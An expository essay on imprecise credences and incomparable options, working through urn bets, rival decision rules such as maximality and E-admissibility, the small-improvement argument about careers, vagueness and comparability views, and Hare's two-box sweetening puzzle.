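# Imprecise credences and the comparability of options: when a choice becomes arbitrary

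## Ranges of probability and the verdicts they allow

A credence is a degree of belief, measured on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the traditional account, called Bayesianism, a rational person has one exact credence in every proposition she considers and picks the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of 20. On this account any two options can be ranked, because either one has a higher expected value or the two are equal.

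An imprecise credence is a degree of belief given by a range or set of probabilities, because the evidence does not single out one number. The best-known defenders of imprecise credences include the philosophers Isaac Levi and James M. Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley. If probabilities come in ranges, so do expected values, and one option can have a higher expected value than another on some of the probabilities and a lower one on others. Many who accept ranges conclude that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and the two are not equal either. Philosophers dispute both the ranges and this conclusion. The dispute matters for more than wagers, since a choice between two charities can also depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to specify precisely.

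### Why some evidence gives a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) starts with the question of how likely it is that the world will be more than four degrees warmer by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why the answer isn't 0.75001. This is partly because people can't inspect their own minds that finely, which a Bayesian can accept. Levi, Walley and Joyce make the stronger claim that even a perfect reasoner with the same thin evidence would lack an exact credence, and would be right to lack one.

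Adam Elga, who rejects the imprecise view, supplied a memorable example of it. A stranger in the street pulls things out of a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should a bystander be that the next thing out will be toothpaste? *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr, 2019) uses the case to introduce the imprecise view before arguing against it. The evidence does not obviously favour a credence of 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21, so on the imprecise view, anyone who settles on one of these numbers does so without justification.

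Joyce argues for imprecise credences by comparing two coins. The first has landed heads in roughly half of a hundred observed tosses. The second comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and nobody has tossed it yet. A Bayesian will typically give heads a credence of 0.5 in both cases, for the first coin because the record supports it and for the second because nothing favours either side. Joyce would keep 0.5 for the first coin and give the second the whole range from 0 to 1. In a passage that Carr quotes, he complains that an exact credence about an unknown coin commits its holder to extremely definite beliefs about repeated tosses. For example, a person who spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases must put the probability of ten heads in a row at exactly 1 in 11, and it is hard to see what she has learned about the coin that would justify that figure.

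Bayesians reply that their account does register the difference between the coins, because one more toss would hardly change the credence about the first but would change the credence about the other a good deal. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can't justify preferring to bet on the first coin. Many people have preferences of this kind. In Daniel Ellsberg's famous example, there are ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many experimental subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", though some later experiments found this pattern to be rarer than its fame suggests. No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.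 Allowing a range of probabilities removes the conflict, since red has probability 1/3 while blue has anything from 0 to 2/3.

Carr objects that ranges have the same problem they were meant to solve. If nothing about toothpaste and jellyfish justifies 0.5 over 0.51, then nothing justifies the range 0.2 to 0.8 over the range 0.2 to 0.80001. She thinks people should keep exact credences and be uncertain about which exact credence they ought to have. Her objection is serious in the jellyfish case but much weaker where the evidence itself supplies the endpoints, so an urn is a better example for working out how ranges affect a choice.

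### The urn

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and all anyone knows about the mix is that between 40% and 70% of the balls are red. A bet pays 100 if a ball drawn at random is red and nothing if it is black. The payoffs are in units of value, so each further unit is worth as much as the last.

Each possible share of red gives a probability function, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as 0.4 to red and 0.6 to black. A person's *representor*, a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is the set of all probability functions that her evidence and principles allow. Joyce, who credits Elga with the idea, pictures it as a committee in which every member has one exact opinion. A function that gives red the probability r gives the bet an expected value of 100 × r. The bet's *expected-value range* is the set of expected values it has across the representor. Here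 the range is 40 to 70.

The urn contains a definite share of red, say 58%, but that is a fact about the urn. A credence belongs to a person who hasn't looked inside it, so the share doesn't make the probability of red 0.58 for that person, even as an unknown value.

Perhaps a person who seems to have a range of credences does have one exact credence and can't tell what it is. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, carefully distinguishes this from the view he defends, because a theorist might use the same set of functions to represent both. His "strict Bayesian" is committed to a single probability but may be unable to identify it. His "quasi Bayesian" has no such single probability. She may know her own mind perfectly well and regard every value from 0.4 to 0.7 as permissible. Levi calls the strict Bayesian's state "imprecise" and the quasi Bayesian's "indeterminate".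 Most later writers use "imprecise" for both, and from here on the word refers to the state Levi called indeterminate.

The two people behave differently, too. Add a mirror-image bet that pays 100 on black, with a range of 30 to 60, and suppose that someone will offer only one of the two bets, with a sure 49 as the alternative. Whatever the strict Bayesian's hidden credence is, she gives either red or black a probability of at least 0.5, so at least one of the bets is worth 50 or more to her. If she prefers 49 to the red bet, she must therefore prefer the black bet to 49. The quasi Bayesian may keep the 49 whichever bet is offered. Levi makes the same point with a pair of gambles that win 55 or lose 45, with a sure 0 as the alternative.

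Further thought will not turn the one person into the other, either. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes an ideal agent who reflects instantly and without effort, and he holds that even her probabilities may stay imprecise until she gets new information. In the urn case, drawing a few sample balls would provide such information and narrow the range.

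A range can still be reduced to a single number by assigning probabilities to the functions in it and averaging them. If every share from 40% to 70% gets equal weight, the probability of red is 0.55 and the bet is worth exactly 55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this works, but notes that anyone who decides by the average has gone back to an exact credence, which removes the incomparability along with the range. A defender of ranges can also object that nothing in the information given about the urn supports equal weights.

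### Better, worse and neither

One option *dominates* another when it has the higher expected value on every function in the representor. Under *maximality*, the rule Walley endorses, a chooser prefers A to B only if A dominates B, and she may take any option that no available alternative dominates.

The red bet's expected advantage over a sure 30 is 100r − 30, which runs from 10 to 40 as r goes from 0.4 to 0.7, so the bet dominates. Against a sure 75 its advantage runs from −35 to −5, so the sure 75 dominates. Against a sure 50 it runs from −10 to 20, because the representor contains some functions on which r is below 0.5 and the 50 is better, and others on which r is above 0.5 and the bet is better. Under maximality the bet and the 50 are therefore incomparable, and the chooser may take either.

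Being undecided between the bet and the sure 50 differs from being indifferent. As the philosopher Mark Kaplan put it, an indifferent person has determined that the options are equally preferable, and an undecided person has not. A small improvement to one option separates the two states. If the bet and the sure 50 were exactly equal, a sure 51 would beat the bet, because it beats the sure 50. But the bet's advantage over 51 ranges from −11 to 19, which still includes zero, so the sure 51 does not beat the bet. Philosophers have mostly used examples about careers and pay rises to debate whether this resistance to small improvements proves incomparability outside the urn.

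The sure payment dominates the bet only if it rises above 70, a bonus of more than 20. If the urn held between 49.5% and 50.5% red, the bet's range would be 49.5 to 50.5, and one extra unit would be enough. The verdict depends on the *degree of imprecision*, which is the width of the range relative to the difference between the options.

The definitions differ slightly when a sure amount is exactly at the edge of the bet's range of expected values. A sure 40 is as good as the bet if 40% of the balls are red, and worse on every other probability function. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, counts the bet as strictly preferred only if it is better by some positive amount even in the worst case. The worst case here is a tie, so the bet is not strictly preferred. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, counts an option as dominated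 if it is never better and sometimes worse, and would rule out the sure 40. This difference does not affect what follows.

Incomparability also shows in behaviour when no bonuses are involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician Bruno de Finetti assumed that anyone who refuses to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this, and Walley built a theory in which a person can refuse to do either. In that theory, the bottom of the range is the most she would pay for a bet and the top is the least she would accept for it. She would buy the red bet below 40 and sell it above 70, but at 50 she would do neither.

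### Why overlapping ranges settle nothing

The sure payments make the method look simpler than it is, because a sure payment has no range. Two options are comparable when their ranges lie apart, but they can also be comparable when their ranges overlap.

Suppose a second bet on the same draw as the red bet pays 101 on red and 1 on black, one unit more than the red bet pays in either case. Its expected value ranges from 41 to 71, which overlaps almost entirely with the red bet's range of 40 to 70. Yet the second bet is clearly better, because it is worth exactly one unit more on every probability function. The overlap does not make the choice arbitrary, because a low value for the second bet and a high value for the red bet come from different possible urns, and the chooser faces only one.

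The opposite can happen with the ranges still identical. Adding a sure 10 to the black bet makes it pay 110 on black and 10 on red. Its expected value is then 110 − 100r, which is 70 when 40% of the balls are red and 40 when 70% are. Its range is therefore 40 to 70, the same as that of the red bet. But the advantage of the red bet over this one is 200r − 110, which ranges from −30 to 30. That range is twice as wide as the range of either bet's value.

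The comparison therefore depends on the range of EV(A) − EV(B), with the difference computed separately for each probability function. A dominates if the whole range is above zero, and B dominates if it is all below zero. If the range contains both positive and negative values, the options are incomparable under maximality, and if the difference is always zero, they are exactly equal. Troffaes uses this difference to define strict preference. For example, the red bet plus 1 is worth one unit more than the plain red bet under every admissible probability function, but comparing their separate ranges does not show this.

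The same loss of information can occur one step earlier, with the probabilities themselves. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone who makes three judgments about a football match: the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgments put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. Consider a gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw. Its expected value can't be below 0, because a win is at least as likely as a draw. But if we keep only the three ranges, the lowest possible expected value drops to −1/6, because the ranges allow a win at 1/3 together with a draw at 1/2, a combination the second judgment rules out.

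### Five rules on one urn

Maximality is one of several rules for choosing with a representor, and whether options are ever judged incomparable depends on which rule the chooser follows.

Under *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, she may choose an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the representor. Under *interval dominance*, she prefers A to B only if A's lowest expected value is above B's highest. Worst-case choice, also called Γ-maximin (Γ, capital gamma, stands for the set of probabilities), ranks options by their lowest expected value. The midpoint rule ranks them by the value halfway between their lowest and highest. Both belong to a family of rules named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which score an option at α times its lowest expected value plus (1 − α) times its highest, with α anywhere from 0 to 1. Worst-case choice sets α = 1 and the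 midpoint rule sets α = ½.

| Choice | Difference, function by function | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance | Worst case | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bet or sure 30 | 10 to 40 | bet | bet | bet | bet | bet |
| Red bet or sure 50 | −10 to 20 | incomparable | either | incomparable | sure 50 | bet |
| Red bet or sure 51 | −11 to 19 | incomparable | either | incomparable | sure 51 | bet |
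| Red bet or sure 75 | −35 to −5 | sure 75 | sure 75 | sure 75 | sure 75 | sure 75 |
| Red bet plus 1, or red bet | 1 throughout | bet plus 1 | bet plus 1 | incomparable | bet plus 1 | bet plus 1 |
| Red bet, or black bet plus 10 | −30 to 30 | incomparable | either | incomparable | equal | equal |

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the same choices throughout the table because, as Troffaes notes, they coincide whenever there are only two options. E-admissibility only determines which options a person may choose and does not rank them. When it permits two options, Levi interprets them as not comparable with respect to expected value. With three or more options the two rules can differ, as in the case of saving one life for sure or gambling on saving a hundred.

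Interval dominance returns "incomparable" more often than any of the other rules, and in the fifth row that verdict is absurd. The rule compares the ranges but ignores that they come from the same urn. Troffaes suggests using it as a quick first filter, since the better rules also reject whatever it rejects. He tested these rules, apart from the midpoint, on six bets on a coin with a 28% to 70% chance of heads. Interval dominance left five of the six bets standing, maximality four and E-admissibility three. Worst-case choice left only one, the bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin falls.

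Worst-case choice and the midpoint rule never return "incomparable", because each gives every option a single score, and any two scores can be compared. In the last row, the red bet and the improved black bet are equal under both rules in the ordinary sense, so adding one unit to either bet makes it the better option. Every rule in the Hurwicz family scores options this way. The Hurwicz score for the red bet is 70 − 30α, so a person who uses α = 2/3 is indifferent between the bet and a sure 50, and will take a sure 51 over the bet.

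The main attraction of such rules is that they always give an answer. Worst-case choice also recovers the common pattern of choices with Ellsberg's marbles. A bet on red has a worst case of 1/3 and a bet on blue has a worst case of 0, while "blue or yellow" is sure of 2/3 and "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. The midpoint rule finds a tie in both pairs. But the worst-case rule can reverse its choice for bad reasons. Between the plain red bet and a sure 50, it picks the 50. If the chooser also gets a free black bet whichever she takes, the red and black bets together pay 100 for certain, while 50 plus the black bet is worth between 80 and 110, so the rule now picks the red bet. Yet the free bet adds the same expected value to both options under each probability function, so the difference between them hasn't changed. Bradley produces a reversal of the same kind with a die and a coin,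 and counts it against the rule.

His second complaint also applies to using the midpoint. Suppose a coin's bias is completely unknown, and compare two bets that each pay 1, one if the next toss lands heads and the other if the next ten tosses all do. Both have a range from 0 to 1. The single toss is the better bet on every probability function except the two extremes, where the coin always or never lands heads and the bets tie. Any rule that uses only the ends of a range has to treat these bets alike, which repeats the overlap mistake.

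Levi gives worst-case reasoning a smaller role. When E-admissibility leaves several options open, a person may pick the one with the best worst case, provided she doesn't claim that it is better than the others. The options remain incomparable. Bradley interprets all the permissive rules similarly. A vegetarian who rules out the meat dishes on a menu has not thereby decided that the remaining dishes are equally good, and maximality too only rules options out. Its critics think it rules out too few, especially when a single probability function that differs from the rest is enough to keep an option permissible.

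### Where the ranges come from

So far the prize has been fixed at 100 and only the share of red has been in doubt. A range of expected values can also arise when the probabilities are exact, if the value of an outcome is not. Weirich's example is a college graduate considering medical school, who may have no exact probability of succeeding there and no exact measure of how much she would like life as a physician. She lacks the experience needed for the second, and on Weirich's account reflection can't supply it, just as it can't supply missing evidence.

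Suppose the prize in the urn bet is no longer 100 but a month in a city the chooser has never seen, worth somewhere between 80 and 120 to her. Even if she knows that exactly 55% of the balls are red, the bet's expected value now ranges from 44 to 66. Levi's formal treatment pairs every permissible probability with every permissible scale of value, so when the share of red is unknown again, the range widens to 32 to 84. The sure 75 then no longer dominates the bet. The difference test can still give a firm answer, though. If someone offers her the month outright, she should take it over the bet, however unsure she is of its value, because having it for certain is better than having it with a probability of at most 0.7.

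Imprecision can also come from outcomes that the chooser has not thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists unawareness of a prospect, along with conflicting evidence and conflicting values, among the reasons why a person may be unable to put an exact figure on her attitudes. Suppose one ball in twenty is neither red nor black, and drawing it has an effect that the chooser has never considered. She could add "something else" to her list of outcomes and give it a value anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. This would move the bet's expected value by up to 50 in either direction, which outweighs everything she knows about red and black. The limit of 1,000 is itself arbitrary, since she had no better reason to choose it than 500 or 10,000.

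## Two careers and a small pay rise

A person can know every relevant fact about two options and still be unable to rank them. In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. He is equally suited to both and equally likely to succeed in either, so probabilities don't affect the choice. The careers are good in different ways, and neither seems better overall. Raz thought they were not equally good either, and his reason has become the standard argument for incomparability.

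### Ten dollars

The philosopher Ruth Chang, who named it the small-improvement argument, adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. It goes like this:

1. The career in music is neither better nor worse than the career in law.
2. The career in music with ten dollars added is better than the same career without them.
3. The career in music with ten dollars added is not better than the career in law.
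4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

If the careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so a ten-dollar raise would make music better than law. Hardly anyone thinks it would. So the careers aren't equal, and since neither is better, they are incomparable. The urn case worked the same way, because the sure 51 was better than the sure 50 but not better than the red bet.

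According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. In Derek Parfit's version, a poet and a novelist compete for a literary prize, and neither is the worse writer. A second poet enters who is slightly better than the first, but who doesn't seem better than the novelist.

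Many philosophers argue for incomparability more directly. They point out that nothing fixes the rate at which, say, the intensity of a pain should trade off against its length. This makes it hard to believe that either of two very different ordeals is worse, but it is less effective against the claim that they are equally bad, because a tie is a natural verdict when each option is better in some respect. The small improvement is meant to rule out the tie.

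The argument may rule out too many ties. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) imagine the head of a hiring committee who remarks that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant asks whether she really means that one more term as a teaching assistant would have put either candidate ahead. She doesn't, and her remark was fine. They suggest that "equally good" has looser and stricter uses, and that people judge music and law by a loose standard, on which neither is better, then switch to a strict one when someone mentions ten dollars. If so, no single standard makes all the premises true. But a defender of the argument can insist on the strict standard throughout and ask again whether music with the extra ten dollars beats law. Most people would still hesitate to say that it does, and there are several explanations for this.

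### Why the raise doesn't settle it

Raz accepts the judgements. He holds that neither career is better than the other, that they aren't equally good, and that more knowledge wouldn't change this. He then has to explain what justifies the eventual choice. Some philosophers hold that a person can justify taking an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and by that standard the person can't justify either career. Amartya Sen has a weaker standard, under which an option need only be not worse than any alternative. By Sen's standard, which resembles maximality, the person may take up either career.

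Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks a fourth relation holds between them, which she calls being "on a par". Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that no two bearers of value are ever incomparable. By "incomparable" she means that no positive relation holds between them at all, which is narrower than the usual sense, in which careers on a par are incomparable too. The ten-dollar raise doesn't help decide between her view and Raz's, since both of them expect it to make no difference. They disagree about choice, because Chang holds that an objectively rational choice needs some positive relation between the options, and parity is one.

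Chang's main evidence for parity is the chaining argument. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity and imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that runs from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable. Applying this principle at each step back up the line, she infers that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor, including Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they aren't equally creative, she concludes that a fourth relation, parity, holds between them.

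Critics reply that the argument has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which no single added grain turns a few grains into a heap, but a thousand do. In the urn case, a sure 71 is better than the red bet, while a sure 69 is incomparable with it, so a drop of two units can make comparable options incomparable. Chang could answer that a payment and a gamble on the same scale aren't different enough for her principle to apply. But anyone who thinks incomparability comes from a range should expect it to begin abruptly at the end of the range, and so has no reason to accept the principle.

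John Broome thinks the trouble is that "better" is vague. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others there is no definite answer, even if we count their hairs. On his view, music is likewise either better than law, worse or equally good, so the careers are comparable, but there may be no definite fact about which relation holds. People who say that neither career is better should then say only that neither is *definitely* better. Dorr and colleagues point out that people also say "he's not bald, but he's not not bald either", and nobody takes them to be contradicting themselves.

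Broome also tried to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He compares a series of clarinet careers, ordered by salary, with the same legal career. Law is clearly better than the worst paid, and the best paid is clearly better than law. Suppose that those in the middle are incomparable with law. It is hard to believe that this middle zone ends at an exact salary, so near its upper edge there should be a borderline career, M, which is neither definitely better than law nor definitely not better. But law is not better than M. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if law is not better than M, and it isn't definitely false that M is better than law, then M is better than law. M would then not be borderline, which is a contradiction. The edge would therefore have to be exact, and Broome concludes that the zone contains vagueness and no incomparability.

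The argument depends on the collapsing principle, which Carlson (2004) judged dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. Dorr and colleagues, who also favour the vagueness explanation, give a counterexample about weight. Workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is still vague whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier, so by the principle the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the bronze and crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which it plainly doesn't. Without the collapsing principle, vagueness remains a possible explanation of the two careers, but Broome hasn't shown that it is the only one.

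Chang has another objection to the vagueness explanation. Settling a borderline case of baldness by decree leaves nothing to find out, but settling by decree that music is a better career than law seems to leave the real question unanswered. Dorr and colleagues reply with a ladder of better and better careers, alternating between music and law, on which nobody would call either of two neighbours better. People are just as reluctant to say of any two neighbours that one is a good career and the other isn't. Yet the bottom career is not good and the top one is, so "good" must stop applying somewhere. "Good" is certainly vague, and the reluctance feels much the same in both cases. This is a fair reply to Chang's claim about how vagueness feels, but it doesn't show that the reluctance has the same cause.

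A fourth explanation is that there is a true ranking and people don't know it. This is partly right in most real decisions. But in Raz's case the person already knows the salaries, the hours and what each life would be like, so the missing fact would have to be the correct exchange rate between music and money, accurate to within ten dollars.

Ignorance also doesn't explain why he has no preference. Suppose he thinks music is equally likely to be better or worse by 1,000 dollars' worth. The expected difference is zero, so a ten-dollar raise should make him prefer music. If the expected difference wasn't zero, he should have had a preference before the raise. Someone with exact credences about the true ranking can't lack a preference both before and after the raise, so he must either have imprecise credences or be unaware of his own preferences.

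### An objection from the word "better"

Dorr and colleagues defend a principle called Comparability, which applies to any word that has degrees, such as "tall", "funny", "good" or "probable". For any such word F, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The first condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is as tall as the Eiffel Tower. Linguists who study comparative words mostly take the principle for granted, while many philosophers, especially ethicists, reject it. If it is true, any two careers, bets or probabilities are comparable.

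Part of their evidence is an everyday inference: "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better." This sounds perfectly safe, but it would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable, because the premise could then be true and the conclusion false. Other relations don't work like this. For example, nobody who hears that a carburettor is not part of a computer infers that the computer is part of the carburettor. Someone can also sensibly say "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" without assuming that the papers are comparable, which counts against the suggestion that the inference sounds safe only because people who compare two papers take their comparability for granted.

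Another inference causes more trouble for Raz. If one career is good and another is not, the good one is surely better. In the series of clarinet careers, each again pays ten dollars more than the last. If Raz is right, for any two neighbours there should be some legal career that is incomparable with both. The worst clarinet careers are not good and the best ones are, so somewhere a career that isn't good sits next to one that is. If the legal career that is supposedly incomparable with both is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

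A defender of incomparability could say that it stops at the border of "good", so that no legal career is incomparable with both a good career and one that is not good. But the same argument works for "very good" and "extremely good", so incomparability would have to stop at those borders too, for no apparent reason. Johan Gustafsson instead rejects the inference that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) answers the arguments that start from this inference.

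A defender can also explain why the inference sounds safe. Suppose there are many acceptable ways to weigh music against money. If one career is good on all of them and another on none, the first is better on every weighting. The inference fails only for careers that are good on some weightings and not on others, and people hesitate to call those careers good. Dorr and colleagues consider a similar defence, that the inference is reliable whenever people know the premises, and object that it doesn't explain a general statement like "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't".

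The weightings can also explain that statement, because it is true on each of them. But "one of these two careers is at least as good as the other" is also true on each weighting, so a defender who gives this explanation has accepted the wording of Comparability. She can still hold that neither career is better on every acceptable weighting, and under maximality that is enough to leave the choice open. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "better" means. The rest is about whether a person could have reason to prefer an option that is better on only some of the weightings.

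Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) also argue, in *Consequences of comparability*, that preferring music to law is the same as liking it more, and that liking comes in degrees. They conclude that anyone, rational or not, who has any preferences about each of two options must either prefer one or be indifferent. They infer from the rarity of exact ties that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do, although he may be permitted to do something else.

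Their argument about credence starts with urns. For every proportion of red balls in an urn, there could be someone who knows the proportion and whose credence in drawing red matches it. If Comparability is true, anyone who is at all confident that it will rain is more confident of rain than each of these people is of drawing red, less confident, or equally confident. She might be more confident than someone with 60 red balls in 100, but less confident than someone with 63. Finer proportions narrow the gap until only one number fits all the comparisons, and that number is her credence. If this is right, nobody has imprecise credences in Levi's sense. People who believe their credences are imprecise have exact ones but don't know what they are, like Levi's "strict Bayesian".

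John Maynard Keynes rejected the premise of this argument a century ago. In a passage that Dorr and colleagues quote, he asks whether rain is always more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not when people set out for a walk. He thought that sometimes none of these is true, and that taking or leaving the umbrella is then "an arbitrary matter". *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, likewise treats comparisons of confidence as basic and numbers as a way of representing them, but it allows some comparisons to have no answer. Representing the state of mind of a person with such gaps takes a set of probability functions. The urns therefore show that exact credences follow if comparisons are complete, and Keynes could accept that. The case for complete comparisons still depends on the everyday inferences.

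Other critics question the step from claims about language to claims about minds. If preferring an option means being disposed to choose it, someone may reliably choose the better-paid music career over the worse-paid one but have no settled disposition when the alternative is law. If it means judging the option better, he may have made no judgement about music and law. Dorr and colleagues answer that both accounts get ordinary preference wrong. A person can, for instance, prefer vanilla to chocolate without being sure that vanilla is better. They also accept that credence can be defined by betting behaviour, as Walley's buying and selling prices suggest, and that credence so defined can have gaps, but they think this changes the subject from confidence to something less useful.

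Dorr and colleagues acknowledge an unwelcome consequence of their conclusion about preference. If preferring is liking more, nobody can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, because "more" is transitive. Most decision theorists think that irrational people regularly have such preferences. Dorr and colleagues suggest that readers who can't accept complete preferences would do better to keep Comparability and reject the link between preferring and liking more. That would allow for incomplete preferences but not incomparable options, since Comparability applies to "good" directly.

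### Choosing without preferring

A simpler objection is that Raz's person has to take up one career or the other, and whichever he takes, he has ranked it higher, so nothing is really incomparable.

In a 1977 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. A shopper who takes one can of soup from a shelf of identical cans picks it. She chooses only when she takes something because she prefers it. They had indifference in mind, so applying picking to the two careers extends their idea. The cases differ because ten cents off one can would settle the matter for the shopper, while a ten-dollar pay rise doesn't settle it for the would-be clarinettist. But in both cases, taking one option is no evidence of having ranked it above the other.

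Defenders of incomparability add that having to choose gives no reason to choose one option over another. The person has a reason to take up some career, since he would otherwise have no career, but this is not a reason to prefer law to music. An observer might later find a complete ranking that fits everything he did, but he didn't have that ranking when he was deciding, so it couldn't have guided him. He may well have had other reasons, such as wanting to live near his family, and these can settle what he does without making one career better as a career.

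Incomparability doesn't make every choice permissible, either. If the options are law, music, and music with an extra ten dollars, he may take law or the better-paid music career, but he has no justification for taking music without the extra money.

Chang thinks that when a person's options are on a par, he can create a new reason to stay with one of them, such as music, by committing himself to it. Someone who keeps such commitments is also harder to lead through a series of swaps that leaves him worse off.

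The distinction between picking and preferring applies to beliefs too. Builes and colleagues consider people who must guess which of two claims is true. They should guess the one they are more confident of, but if they are not more confident of either, they may guess either. A best guess given under pressure therefore need not reveal an exact credence that the person already had. Builes and colleagues also argue that, as far as accuracy is concerned, a person may move from an imprecise credence to an exact one inside the range without new evidence, but not from an exact credence to an imprecise one. If the second move were allowed, Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets, could adopt the range from 0 to 1 and then settle on 0.9 because it is more fun to believe. If they are right, giving a best guess and sticking to it is not irrational, but the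 evidence still doesn't favour that guess over the others the person could have made.

### From careers back to the urn

The career choice has the same structure as the urn case if ways of weighing music against money take the place of probabilities. Suppose the advantage of music over law is worth between −$20,000 and $30,000, depending on which acceptable weighting is used. A $10 raise in the music career moves the range to −$19,990 to $30,010, so music is still ahead on some weightings and behind on others. Only a raise of more than $20,000 would put it ahead on all of them. The small-improvement test therefore works the same way in both cases and can rule out equality in each.

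Raz's example can't show that careers and bets are incomparable for the same reason. Everyone agrees on how to rank the possible results of the red bet, since 100 is better than 50 and 50 is better than nothing, but the chooser lacks evidence about the urn. If she learned that 58% of the balls were red, the bet would be worth 58 and would beat the sure 50. No such discovery would settle the choice between careers. Parfit says this kind of imprecision would remain even if people knew all the facts. A person can consistently believe that all outcomes can be ranked and that thin evidence makes some bets incomparable. Someone else can consistently agree with Raz about careers and insist on exact probabilities for everything. The case for incomparable bets therefore has to rest on arguments like Joyce's and Levi's about what the evidence supports, rather than on Raz's example.

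The rival explanations don't carry over equally well. The chooser's ignorance of the urn's share of red doesn't support the ignorance explanation, because that share was never one of her credences. Vagueness can't explain the urn's range, because its endpoints are exactly 40% and 70%, and Broome's argument needs vague borders. That argument is relevant in the toothpaste and jellyfish case, where nobody can say exactly where the range should end. Comparability applies unchanged to both kinds of case, because "likely" and "confident" have degrees just as "good" does. Someone who rejects it for values because music and money are too different to weigh would need a separate reason to reject it for probabilities.

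## Two closed boxes and an added dollar

Ten extra dollars did not make music a better career than law, but even one dollar may be enough to settle a choice when a person can't see which option she is getting. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two prizes, A and B, even when a dollar is added to either one. A fair coin toss determines which prize goes into which of two closed boxes. She then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box, and she can take one box home. She is clearly permitted to take the box with the dollar, and Hare asks whether she is required to.

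Let A be a voucher for a ski holiday in the Alps, as in the restatement of the puzzle in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, and let B be a voucher for a beach holiday. Suppose that, depending on which acceptable way of weighing them we use, the ski holiday is worth anywhere from $300 less to $300 more than the beach holiday.

### The argument for the dollar

On one acceptable weighting, the ski holiday is worth $300 more than the beach holiday. The right-hand box is then better by $301 if it holds the ski voucher and worse by $299 if it holds the beach voucher. The two cases are equally likely, so the right-hand box is better by $1 on average. If the ski holiday is worth d dollars more, the right-hand box is better by 1 + d in one case and by 1 − d in the other, so its average advantage is exactly $1 on every acceptable weighting. The right-hand box therefore dominates, with weightings in place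 of probabilities, and under maximality she must take it.

The dollar doesn't have to add the same value to both prizes. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, lets a bonus add r to one prize and s to the other. The advantage is then half of r + s, which is positive whenever r and s are both positive.

Hare also has an argument that needs no weightings. In a simpler game, the coin decides whether A or B goes into a single box, and the chooser may take the box with or without an extra dollar. She should clearly take the dollar. Taking it gives her an even chance of A plus a dollar and B plus a dollar, the same chances as the right-hand box in the original game. Refusing it gives her the same chances as the left-hand box. If only the possible results and their probabilities matter, she must therefore take the right-hand box in the original game.

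Hare builds a decision theory called prospectism on this idea. It works like E-admissibility, but replaces probability functions with complete rankings that respect the chooser's existing preferences. No such ranking puts the left-hand box first, so prospectism doesn't permit choosing it.

### The argument for taking either box

If she could look inside, she would find either the ski voucher and a dollar on the right and the beach voucher on the left, or the beach voucher and a dollar on the right and the ski voucher on the left. In both cases she would have no preference. She already knows this, so it seems that she may adopt that attitude now and take either box. Hare calls the theory that follows this reasoning deferentialism. He finds both lines of argument powerful but leans towards prospectism. In a summary of the paper on his website, he describes the problem as a fork in the road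 for decision theorists.

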